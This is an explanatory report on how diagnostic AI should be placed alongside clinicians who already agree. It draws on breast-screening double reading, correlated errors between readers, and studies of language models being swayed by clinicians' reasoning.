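# How clinical AI should weigh in when several clinicians already agree

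## The decision and the people who make it

Hospitals and screening programmes often have more than one clinician judge the same case. Many are now adding a diagnostic model, software that takes an image or a patient's record and returns a judgment about disease. The hospital has to decide how to use that judgment when the clinicians already agree. It can run the model without giving it their conclusion, give it their conclusion first, or pass on the model's judgment only when it differs from theirs. Much of the evidence comes from breast cancer screening, because most programmes outside the United States have two people read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts) and keep a record of what each decided.

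Radiologists in the north-east of Scotland studied the mammogram of a woman named Barbara and saw no cancer. Mia, a program made by the London company Kheiron, marked the same images as suspicious. Barbara had a 6 mm tumour and was treated with an operation and five days of radiotherapy. According to the BBC's *NHS AI test spots tiny cancers missed by doctors*, she had noticed no symptoms and might otherwise have waited three years for her next mammogram.

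Nearly all of Mia's flags like that one were false alarms. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mia flagged 1,345 examinations that the human readers had passed, and that 11 of those women proved to have cancer. A hospital that ignored every such flag would have missed Barbara's tumour, but calling back every flagged woman would have meant further tests for more than 1,300 others.

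### Double reading, step by step

In double reading, two clinicians each read the same examination. *Breast screening*, guidance from the National Health Service (NHS), makes it mandatory. The readers work from two images of each breast, one from above and one from the side. The first reader, usually a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, checks them for signs of cancer and enters a decision, either a normal result with another invitation in three years or a recall, which means calling the woman back for further tests. A second reader then checks the same images.

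Centres differ on whether the second reader knows what the first one decided or is "blinded" to it. In England, the screening software can hide the first opinion behind the word "Entered". *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) found 14 centres that blinded the second reader, 23 that did not, and 6 that mixed the two. In the north-east of Scotland, the second reader starts out blinded but may choose to look at the first opinion, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023). The records used in that study did not show who had looked.

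If the two decisions differ, the case usually goes to arbitration, where a further reader or a panel makes the final decision. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers wanted to recall, to keep recalls down. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for five NHS services. The three that arbitrated only disagreements sent 2.7% to 3.9% of cases to arbitration, and the two that arbitrated every recall sent 5.6% and 12.1%. If both readers pass a case, the woman gets a normal result, and no one looks at the images again until her next visit unless something prompts a review.

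In Cooper and colleagues' records on 1.1 million women, the two readers disagreed on only 3.57% of cases when the second reader was blinded and 3.37% when not. But most of the agreement was on images that both readers thought normal. When the first reader wanted a recall, a blinded second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time. These figures imply that for every 1,000 women whose second reader is blinded, both readers pass about 933, both want to recall about 31, and they disagree on about 36.

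The second reader finds cancers that the first one misses. In Dutch screening, adding a blinded second reader raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 examinations and the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6% (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*).

### Counting right and wrong calls

The table below takes the results that Cooper and colleagues report for blinded double reading, after arbitration, and scales them down to 1,000 women.

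| | Cancer | No cancer known | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 9 | 31 | 40 |
| Not recalled | 2 | 958 | 960 |
| Total | 11 | 989 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the readers recall, here 9 of 11, or 82%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom they do not recall, here 958 of 989, or 97%. Positive predictive value is the share of recalled people who have the disease, here 9 of 40, or about 22%. The two women with cancer whom the readers did not recall had interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening round.

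Sensitivity is the hardest of these to measure, because a missed cancer is not counted until somebody finds it. Kelly and colleagues tested a Google model on the mammograms of 115,973 women. When they counted only the cancers that screening had found at the time, the model's sensitivity was 91%. When they added interval cancers and those found at the next screening round, it was 54%, and the first human reader's was 44%. Readers therefore cannot compare sensitivities from two studies without knowing which cancers each study counted.

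Someone also has to set a model's operating point, the score above which it flags a case. Suppose a model had assessed the 1,000 women in the table with the same results, and that a lower operating point would have caught one of the two missed cancers but raised 50 more false alarms. Sensitivity would rise to 10 of 11, or 91%. Specificity would fall to 92%, and the positive predictive value would halve, to 10 of 91. The screening programme has to decide whether that is a good trade by weighing the consequences of a missed cancer against those of a needless recall.

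An operating point may also need to change after it is set. Kelly and colleagues chose one using older data, then ran the model in the background at two London services. It flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the team had to make the operating point stricter.

### Where a model can sit

The main places for a model differ in what goes into it and in what the clinicians see, and when.

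| Role | What the model receives | What the clinicians see |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | The images | The human reader sees nothing from the model; an arbiter learns of a disagreement |
| Additional reader | The images | Nothing until they have passed the case; then a further reader sees the model's marks |
| Prompt after a decision | The images | The reader records an opinion first and sees the marks afterwards |
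| Sorter before reading | The images | Sometimes a score or marks; the score decides how many people read the case |
| Adviser to a ward team | Notes, test results and whatever the team types | A written answer, which they can question further |

As second reader, the model replaces one of the two humans. It produces an independent report, meaning one made without access to anyone else's opinion on the case, and if it disagrees with the human reader, the case goes to arbitration. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, and this was the most common arrangement among them. On average it found about as many cancers as two humans did. But with only one human reader, most cases no longer have two clinicians whose agreement the model could weigh in on. The arbiter may also have less information, because the English screening software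 prompts for a reason with every recall and the model that Kelly and colleagues tested does not supply one.

Using AI as an additional reader keeps both human readers in place. In the Scottish evaluation, de Vries and colleagues withheld Mia's results from the readers until ordinary double reading, including any arbitration, had ended without a recall. If Mia had flagged the case, further readers then saw the areas it had marked. AI-only flags matter most here. These are cases that the model marks as suspicious and every human reader passed as normal. Not all of the 11 extra cancers fit that description, because four had already been through arbitration, so someone had probably had doubts about them.

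In studies of "sequential reading", the radiologist records an interpretation before seeing the program's marks and another afterward. If the program marks something in a case the radiologist has just cleared, that same radiologist judges whether the mark is right. Some hospitals instead overlay the marks on the images during the reading, so nobody records an unaided opinion.

Marking images for readers is also the oldest of these uses, and its history is not encouraging. The US regulator approved computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, in 1998. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms. Experiments had looked promising. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists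 read a test set with many previously missed cancers, and the marks raised their sensitivity from 32.2% to 42.1%, though false alarms rose as well. In an English randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), one reader with the software detected 198 of 227 cancers and two readers without it detected 199, though the software led to slightly more recalls. Then Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 625,625 mammograms read with or without the software in ordinary American practice. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 either way. They explain that, even on an optimistic view, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer found. The study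 was observational, so differences between the clinics could have affected the results, but a large hidden benefit seems unlikely. Today's models are a different and stronger technology, but it is still fair to ask whether people using them can pick out the correct marks among many false ones.

A sorter works before anyone has read the case. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the model scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the cases with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists saw the model's marks only on cases that scored 8 or more, so a reader who saw marks could infer a high score. Other versions let the model pass the lowest-scoring cases with no human reader. In Italy, ten scientific societies call for AI to choose between single and double reading, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI* reports.

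The adviser to a ward team is a different sort of program from the image classifiers used for most of the other roles in the table. An image classifier takes in the pixels of an image and returns a score, often with the suspicious areas outlined. It has no input for opinions, so two radiologists' agreement about a mammogram doesn't change its score. This keeps the score independent but also excludes useful information. Mia, for example, had no access to patients' histories and flagged cysts that earlier scans had already shown to be harmless.

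A language model on a ward works from text, which may include the admission note, blood results, referral letter and a doctor's typed question. The clinicians' conclusions usually appear somewhere in that text. Suppose that two doctors have agreed on pneumonia and one of them asks the model what else might explain the patient's breathlessness. The note records pneumonia, the drug chart lists antibiotics, and the question implies that pneumonia is the leading answer. Deleting the line marked "diagnosis" would leave some of these clues in place. A hospital therefore has to make arrangements if it wants an independent report from a language model, whereas an image classifier provides one by default.

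Even the classifier is only partly independent. Kheiron trained its software on more than five million old mammograms with known diagnoses, and it pays 12 radiologists to label images, according to The Irish Times' *Using AI to detect breast cancer that doctors miss* (2023). Although the model isn't given these two readers' opinions about this woman, it has learned partly from what radiologists in general look for, and it may miss some of the same things they do.

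### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first opinion one meets or forms, and it happens among clinicians even without AI. Cooper and colleagues estimated that when the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening visit, a second reader who could see that decision also recalled her 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for one who could not. When the first reader had not recalled the woman, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time, whether or not they could see the first decision. The size of the effect is uncertain because centres that blind second readers may differ in other ways from those that don't. Seniority also seems to matter. In the earlier Scottish study, de Vries and colleagues found that second readers agreed more often with a first reader who was more experienced than they were.

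Automation bias means following a machine's suggestion when one's own reading of the evidence would have been better. The same Scottish study cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions from an AI swayed radiologists at every level of experience, especially the least experienced. It can also do harm when software makes no suggestion. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier reader study in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked.

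Influence in either direction matters because a further opinion is most useful when it could have come out differently. If the clinician or the model just follows the other, the second opinion adds little. Clinicians can't influence an image classifier's output on a given case, so the main safeguard is to control when they see it. With a language model, influence can run both ways at once. In the pneumonia example, the model may repeat the diagnosis because it is in the notes, and the two doctors may then grow more confident because the model agreed with them, even though nobody has reassessed the patient's evidence.

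## Working out what the clinicians' agreement is worth

The classic argument for counting three doctors' agreement as three pieces of evidence is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, and each member has the same chance of being right, above one half. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that learning that one member is wrong gives no hint about the others. Then the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties), approaching 100%. Under these assumptions, three clinicians who are each right 80% of the time would have a correct majority 89.6% of the time.

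In medicine the independence condition usually fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people can fail it without speaking to each other, because anything that affects several voters at once makes them more likely to be right or wrong together. Its examples include evidence they have all seen, methods they have all learned, and distractions such as noise or heat.

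Two radiologists reading the same mammogram see the same images, so if dense tissue hides a tumour from one, it probably hides it from the other. In Dietrich and List's *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, jurors' votes likewise depend on the facts only through the evidence they share. More readers can therefore settle what the images suggest. If the images are misleading, more readers won't help, but a different test, such as an ultrasound scan, might.

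Training has a similar effect, since readers who learned the same warning signs may overlook the same unusual tumours. Some cases are also harder than others. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a software experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

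On a ward, clinicians also influence each other directly. Suppose the first doctor to see the breathless patient writes "pneumonia" in the notes. The second reads the notes before examining the patient, and a consultant then hears the case presented as pneumonia. Three doctors now agree, but perhaps only one of them started from the symptoms. A junior doctor who suspects something else may also be reluctant to contradict the consultant.

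Agreement can lose its value even when nobody is timid or careless, through what economists call an information cascade. Suppose that pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung are equally likely beforehand, and that each doctor's own examination points to the right one 80% of the time. The first two doctors' examinations both point to pneumonia, and they say so. The third doctor's examination points to a clot. With two findings against one, the odds are still four to one in favour of pneumonia, so the third doctor sensibly says pneumonia too. But this doctor would have said pneumonia whatever the examination had shown, so a fourth doctor learns nothing new from the third opinion and is in the same position as the third doctor was. For 4% of patients, the first two doctors will both be wrong, and every later doctor will be wrong with them. The third doctor would have helped more by reporting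 the finding as well as the conclusion.

### The effective number of opinions

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that this number is often very low.

In the simplest case, n clinicians each estimate a quantity, such as a patient's chance of survival. They are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they always make the same error. If one clinician's error has variance σ², the error in the average of all n estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. The average of m independent clinicians would have variance σ² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of opinions:

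**m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

Three opinions correlated at 0.5 therefore count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5.

| Correlation between errors | 2 opinions | 3 opinions | 10 opinions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | None |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The upper limit is 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of colleagues is worth more than two independent ones.

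Agreement among several AI models has the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent voters of similar accuracy. The task wasn't medical, but a hospital should be wary of treating several models' agreement as strong confirmation.

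The formula also supports the best argument for adding a model to a group of clinicians, which is that the model can help without being more accurate than they are, as long as it makes different mistakes. Two clinicians correlated at 0.5 count as 1.3 opinions, and a third clinician like them would bring the total to 1.5. An equally accurate model whose errors correlated with each of theirs at only 0.2 would bring it to about 1.9.

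A low correlation is not always a good sign, though. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) modelled how the correlation between two experts' judgments depends on the information available and how each expert uses it. The correlation rises when the pieces of information overlap and when the experts weigh them alike. It falls when the judgments contain more random error, so two tired radiologists could look more independent because they were making more careless mistakes. They cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts. Such a figure belongs in the formula only if it measures the correlation between the experts' errors, because two doctors who are always right also agree perfectly.

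### A screening case worked through

The formula is for numerical estimates. For a decision between "normal" and "recall", counting the cases that both readers get wrong is clearer. Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and 1,000 of them (1%) have cancer. Each reader flags 80% of the cancers and passes 95% of the women without cancer. How likely is a woman to have cancer if both readers pass her?

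If the readers' errors are independent, they both miss 4% of the cancers (20% × 20%), or 40. They both pass about 89,350 of the 99,000 women without cancer (95% × 95%). Among the women both readers pass, the remaining risk of cancer is 40 in about 89,390, or 0.45 per 1,000.

Now suppose that the two readers' misses are correlated at 0.5. If each reader misses a share q of the cancers, both miss a share q² + ρq(1 − q), where ρ is the correlation. With q = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, that is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The second reader therefore misses 60% of the cancers that the first one missed, instead of 20%. Both readers now pass 120 women who have cancer, and the remaining risk among all the women they both pass is about 1.3 per 1,000.

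Before anyone looked at the images, the risk was 10 per 1,000. One normal reading lowers it to 2.1. A second normal reading would divide that by almost five if it were independent of the first, but because the two are correlated, it divides it by only 1.6. The woman has good reason to feel reassured in either case, but most of the reassurance comes from the first reading.

A model that flags 40% of the cancers both readers missed and 7% of the women without cancer whom they passed would flag 48 women with cancer and about 6,250 without. About 8 in every 1,000 flagged women would have cancer. The Scottish evaluation of Mia had almost the same yield, with 11 cancers among 1,345 flags.

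A model like this is useful because it picks out 48 cancers that two people missed. When it flags a woman, her risk rises to almost six times what it was after the two normal readings. But that earlier risk was so low that she is still slightly less likely to have cancer than the average woman who arrives for screening. For the women it doesn't flag, the risk falls from 1.3 to 0.9 per 1,000.

These results depend on the assumptions that the two readers are equally accurate, that their false alarms are independent, and that every cancer is eventually diagnosed. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

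| Assumption changed | Cancers per 1,000 women both readers pass | Cancers per 1,000 of those women the model flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| The readers' misses are independent | 0.45 | 2.6 |
| Their false alarms are also correlated at 0.5 | 1.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5% of women have cancer | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Each reader catches 70% of cancers | 2.2 | 12.3 |
| Each reader passes 90% of women without cancer | 1.5 | 8.5 |
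| The model flags 25% of the missed cancers | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| The model flags 3.5% of women without cancer | 1.3 | 15.1 |

The correlation between the readers' misses matters most. Assuming the misses are independent cuts both results by about two thirds, more than any other change in the table. It also makes the model look less useful, because it leaves few missed cancers for the model to find. The model's false-alarm rate has the next largest effect on the value of a flag. The hospital can lower that rate with a stricter operating point, but the model would then miss some of the 48 cancers. In every row, more than 98% of the flags are false alarms.

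The 40% is the model's success rate on cancers that two readers have already missed, which are likely to be the difficult ones. A developer's headline sensitivity usually covers all cancers, including the obvious ones, so a hospital that used that figure here would greatly overestimate how many missed cancers the model would catch.

### How often clinicians make the same mistakes

The best direct evidence on shared misses comes from breast screening in Copenhagen and the surrounding region, where two radiologists recorded their decisions independently. In *Screening mammography*, von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018) followed 54,808 women and counted 578 cancers, including those diagnosed up to two years after a normal result. The first reader missed 199 and the second missed 222. If their errors were independent, they would have missed about 76 of the same cancers. The published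 counts imply that they shared between 144 and 153 misses, a correlation of 0.51 to 0.57 between their errors.

Dutch figures give almost the same number. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first reader found 616 cancers and missed 244 that the second reader caught or that came to light later. The blinded second reader caught 82 of those, about a third, whereas an independent reader as good as the first would have caught about 70%. If the two readers were equally sensitive, their misses had a correlation of about 0.53. An older Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, implies a correlation nearer 0.8, since double reading raised average sensitivity only from 63.9% to 68.6%. Second readers in that study were not fully blinded, which may explain part of the difference.

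Some of these cancers were probably impossible to see at the time. Both readers would miss such a tumour, which raises the correlation even if neither made a mistake. These tumours also limit what a model could add by looking at the same images. They don't affect the estimate of a woman's remaining risk, because she will be diagnosed with cancer either way.

Shared false alarms are just as common, and invisible tumours can't explain them. Based on Cooper and colleagues' figures for 382,490 English women whose second reader was blinded, both readers wanted to recall about 9,000 women in whom nobody then found cancer. Independent readers with the same false-alarm rates would have agreed on only about 640. The correlation between the two readers' false alarms is about 0.56, so harmless features that look like cancer to one reader often look like cancer to the other.

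All of this happened with little or no contact between the readers. Blinding can remove their direct influence on each other, but not the effects of shared images and training. Two comparisons give some idea of how much this influence matters.

A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, summarised by Cooper and colleagues, found a sensitivity of 83.1% when the second reader could not see the first reader's decision (blinding) and 75.5% when they could. With blinding, there were fewer interval cancers (1.5 per 1,000 women instead of 2.1) but more false alarms (2.6% of women instead of 2.2%). In England, however, sensitivity was about 82.5% with or without blinding. Blinding there was associated with slightly fewer recalls (3.96% of women instead of 4.16%), and a slightly larger share of the recalled women had cancer.

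Part of the difference comes from how each programme handled disagreements. The Dutch programme recalled every woman on whom the readers differed, so a second reader could change the result only by recalling someone the first had passed. Blinded readers apparently did this more often. The English centres sent disagreements to arbitration, so when second readers went along with a recall decision they could see, some false alarms never reached an arbiter.

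The two studies still conflict on whether seeing "normal" makes a second reader more likely to pass the case, which matters for AI-only flags. The Dutch results suggest it does, while Cooper and colleagues found no such effect. The caution about comparing different English centres applies here too, because even first readers recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded. Blinding seems worthwhile, since neither study found that it led to more missed cancers. But a hospital that blinds its readers should still assume that their misses are correlated at about 0.5.

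### How often a model makes the clinicians' mistakes

A model can add the most if it fails on different cases from the clinicians. Amoei and colleagues give reasons to expect this of language models. Clinicians make errors because they are tired or have recently seen a similar patient. Language models invent facts, and their accuracy can change with the order of the information they are given. But a model trained on doctors' writing may have picked up some of their habits.

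In mammography, AI and human readers miss many of the same cancers. The Google model that Kelly and colleagues tested caught most of the cancers that human screening had found, but only 25% of the interval cancers and 25% of those found at the next screening round. It also flagged 5.7% of women without cancer. With 25% and 5.7% in place of the 40% and 7% in the worked example, about 6 in every 1,000 flagged women would have cancer. Some of the tumours the model missed may not have been visible, as with those the human readers missed.

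*AI for interpreting screening mammograms* describes one way to separate the two kinds of miss. Experienced radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 729 cancer patients, all of which two screening readers had passed. They sorted the cancers into those the readers should have acted on, those with signs too slight to act on, and those that were not visible even with hindsight. According to Amoei and colleagues, the study found that lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

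Even so, the overlap is incomplete. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one of the two human readers with the model, the human and the model together found 231 cancers that the two humans had missed, and missed 40 that the two humans had found. These figures probably overstate the benefit. An arbiter would still have had to agree with the model in many of the 231 cases, and the model flagged more women than the first reader recalled, which makes it easier to catch extra cancers.

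There is much less evidence on language models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared five AI systems with physicians on 150 primary-care cases. All five systems gave the wrong leading diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those every physician who answered was wrong too. Eight cases is a small sample, but the result is consistent with some patients being hard for everyone to diagnose. More hopefully, Amoei and colleagues cite a study by Zöller and colleagues of 2,133 written cases, in which models' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from other models' errors.

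Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to measure how often its clinicians and a model are wrong on the same cases before it adopts the model. Clinicians would record their diagnoses without seeing the model's answers, and the hospital would run the model on the same cases. It would then count the cases in which both were right, only the clinician was wrong, only the model was wrong, or both were wrong. In their invented example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many.

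Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independence, which looks too strict. The two Danish radiologists missed the same cancers about 1.9 times as often as independence predicts, so human double reading would fail the test, yet the second reader still found cancers that the first had missed. The test also requires many cases. At the error rates in the example, a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published a count of the errors its own clinicians share with a language model.

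## Deciding whether the model sees the clinicians' opinions before it reports

An audit of shared errors is informative only if the model reached its answers before seeing the clinicians' diagnoses, and the same is true of its reports in everyday use. Image classifiers can't take in opinions, so the hospital faces this decision mainly with language models and programs that calculate risks from electronic records.

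### What copying would cost

Suppose two clinicians agree on one of two possible diagnoses, and the diagnoses they agree on are right for 80 of every 100 patients. A language model working alone is also right for 80, and its errors are unrelated to the clinicians'. The table compares that model with two others. One sees the clinicians' answer and switches to it in half the cases where it would have disagreed. The other always repeats their answer.

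| Per 100 patients | Never sees their answer | Copies half the time | Always copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Model agrees with the clinicians | 68 | 84 | 100 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 94% | 86% | 80% |
| Clinicians' errors to which the model objects | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

All three are equally accurate, so a hospital couldn't tell them apart by accuracy alone. But when the independent model's answer matches the clinicians', they have good reason to be more confident, and when they are wrong, its answer usually differs from theirs. The model that always copies the clinicians gives them no added reason for confidence and never differs from them when they are wrong. In practice, even an independent report is less informative than this comparison suggests, because a model makes some of the same errors as the clinicians.

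### What the model would miss without the notes

The case for showing the model the clinicians' notes is that they contain facts it can't get elsewhere, such as how the illness began or what a doctor felt when pressing on the abdomen. *A Comparative Assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, and DeepSeek Accuracy* tested the three models on 138 picture cases from a medical textbook's quiz collection. With the image alone, ChatGPT named the right diagnosis in 50.7% of cases, Gemini in 39.9% and DeepSeek in 30.4%. When they were also given a brief history, they reached 80.4%, 72.5% and 75.4%.

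*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* also found a rise in accuracy, on harder material, from 10.6% to 24.0% when the models were given clinical context as well as the image. But some correct answers became wrong, and the models often justified their diagnoses from the text without mentioning any feature of the image. A good history is sometimes enough to reach the diagnosis, so neither rise proves that the models combined the text with the image.

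Withholding the notes altogether would therefore sacrifice a lot for independence. A hospital can try to avoid that loss by splitting the notes in two.

### Findings and conclusions

The hospital could send the model the findings (what somebody saw, felt or measured) and withhold the conclusions somebody inferred from them, as in this version of the pneumonia example.

| Part of the record | Finding | Conclusion |
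|---|---|---|
| Admission note | Three days of cough, temperature of 39 °C | "Likely pneumonia" |
| X-ray report | White patch at the base of the right lung | "Consistent with pneumonia" |
| Blood test | The result | Somebody thought the test worth ordering |
| Drug chart | The patient has taken antibiotics | Somebody suspects an infection |
| Typed question | The patient is breathless | "What else could it be besides pneumonia?" |

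X-ray reports are the easiest to split, because radiologists usually describe the images in a "findings" section and interpret them in a separate "impression". Language models can already write the impression from the findings, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*.

Blood tests and drug charts are harder to separate from the clinicians' opinions. A result reveals that somebody ordered the test, and the model needs to know about any antibiotics because they can make a later test for bacteria come back negative. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, make the same distinction, counting a decision to order a non-routine test as information about the clinician and the test's result as information about the patient.

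One study tested how much clinicians' actions reveal by training a model on billing records from 42.9 million hospital stays. The records listed what the hospital did on the first day and some details about the patient and the hospital, but no test results. The model's predictions were almost as good as those of published models that had full medical records. For predicting death in hospital, it scored 0.89 and the published model scored 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The comparison is rough because the two models used data from different hospitals, but it suggests that a model can predict well largely by picking up on what clinicians already suspect.

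The Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm used in many American hospitals, shows why this matters. Every 20 minutes, it recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested it on 77,582 hospital stays, using the same scale. It scored 0.87 over the whole stay, but 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Doctors had often acted before then, by ordering antibiotics, fluids or certain blood tests. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after the first such order, the score was 0.47, no better than guessing.

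Part of that fall is expected, since hospitals know less about a patient early in the stay. But in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". Although nobody had given the model a diagnosis, doctors who took its alarm as a second opinion would often be relying on a repeat of their own suspicion.

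Software can remove the more obvious conclusions. In *VeriDx* (2026), a language model checks whether the opening description of a case directly states the confirmed diagnosis, and if so, the software deletes that phrase. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) describes a simpler method that cuts off a discharge note at the first heading such as "Discharge Diagnosis". This method keeps the account of the hospital stay and the radiologists' impressions of any scans, either of which may name the disease.

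Sending the image can be pointless if the text includes a radiologist's interpretation. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,000 chest X-rays with their reports and asked whether each X-ray was abnormal. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with both the image and the report, 83% with the report alone, and 67% with the image alone. When the researchers replaced the report with one from a patient with the opposite result, its accuracy fell to 18%. When they kept the report and replaced the image instead, its answer was still correct for the patient described in the report 82% of the time.

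The experiment is a somewhat unfair test of the models, because the dataset's "correct" answers come from radiologists' reports, so a model that relies on the report will score well. But it shows that a model can appear to give a second reading of an image while mostly repeating the first. Supplying only the report's findings section would not fully solve this, since a finding such as "white patch at the base of the right lung" is itself one radiologist's reading. If the hospital wants a second opinion on the image, it should withhold the whole report of that image.

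### What happened when models saw the clinicians' reasoning

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested the effect of clinicians' conclusions directly. They took 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and cut each one off before any clinician's reasoning appeared, leaving in the medications, laboratory values and descriptions of scans. They then asked language models for a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a list of next steps. There were eight models, some with several settings for how long they reason before answering, which made 21 variants in all. Each variant answered every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

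- **Alone:** the model received only the case.
- **Expert reasoning:** it also received a clinician's list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one, and sensible next steps.
- **Misleading reasoning:** the right diagnosis was missing from the clinician's list, and the next steps were ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

In the last two conditions, the instructions told the model to analyse the case for itself and not to mimic the clinician.

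The models' answers moved towards the expert clinician's anyway. Their lists shared three or more diagnoses with the expert's in 65.8% of runs when the models worked alone, and in 93.5% after they saw the expert's list. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

Expert reasoning also raised the share of runs in which the right diagnosis appeared somewhere on the model's list. The average rise was 20.4 percentage points, and the share rose for every variant. Part of this gain is only repetition, because the right diagnosis was always on the expert's list. A program that copied the list could have scored 100% with no medical knowledge. The models also ranked the right diagnosis first more often, which takes more than copying, although a good list of candidates makes the choice easier. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate better reasoning from repetition.

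Misleading reasoning lowered the same measure by an average of 5.4 points, with very large differences between models.

| Model | Change after misleading reasoning, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| Qwen3, standard version | −11.7 |
| GPT-5, reasoning off | −10.4 |
| Qwen3, "thinking" version | −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extended thinking | −3.2 |
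| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | −2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | +0.2 |

For a hospital that wants a check on its clinicians, a gain of 20.4 points against a loss of 5.4 is not a strong argument for showing the model everything. Clinicians who have already listed the right diagnosis gain little from seeing it on the model's list too. The model's list may be their best chance of finding a diagnosis they missed, and exposure does harm in those cases. GPT-5 with reasoning off listed the right diagnosis in 75.5% of runs on its own and 65.1% after seeing the misleading list. A doctor who had missed the diagnosis would therefore have lost about one in seven of the corrections the model could have offered.

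The true loss could be larger, because the misleading list only left out the right diagnosis, whereas two doctors who are wrong together will usually be arguing for another one. It could also be smaller. The researchers removed the diagnosis from every case, easy or hard, but doctors tend to miss the hard ones, which a model working alone might miss too.

A smaller experiment in the same paper used real doctors' mistakes. GPT-4o worked on five cases in which some clinicians had failed to list the right diagnosis. In three, it still listed that diagnosis every time after seeing the clinicians' lists. In the fourth, its success rate fell from 100% to 77.5%, and in the fifth, from 90% to 2.2%. An average over many cases can hide a case like the fifth, where the model would have given a mistaken group of doctors almost no help.

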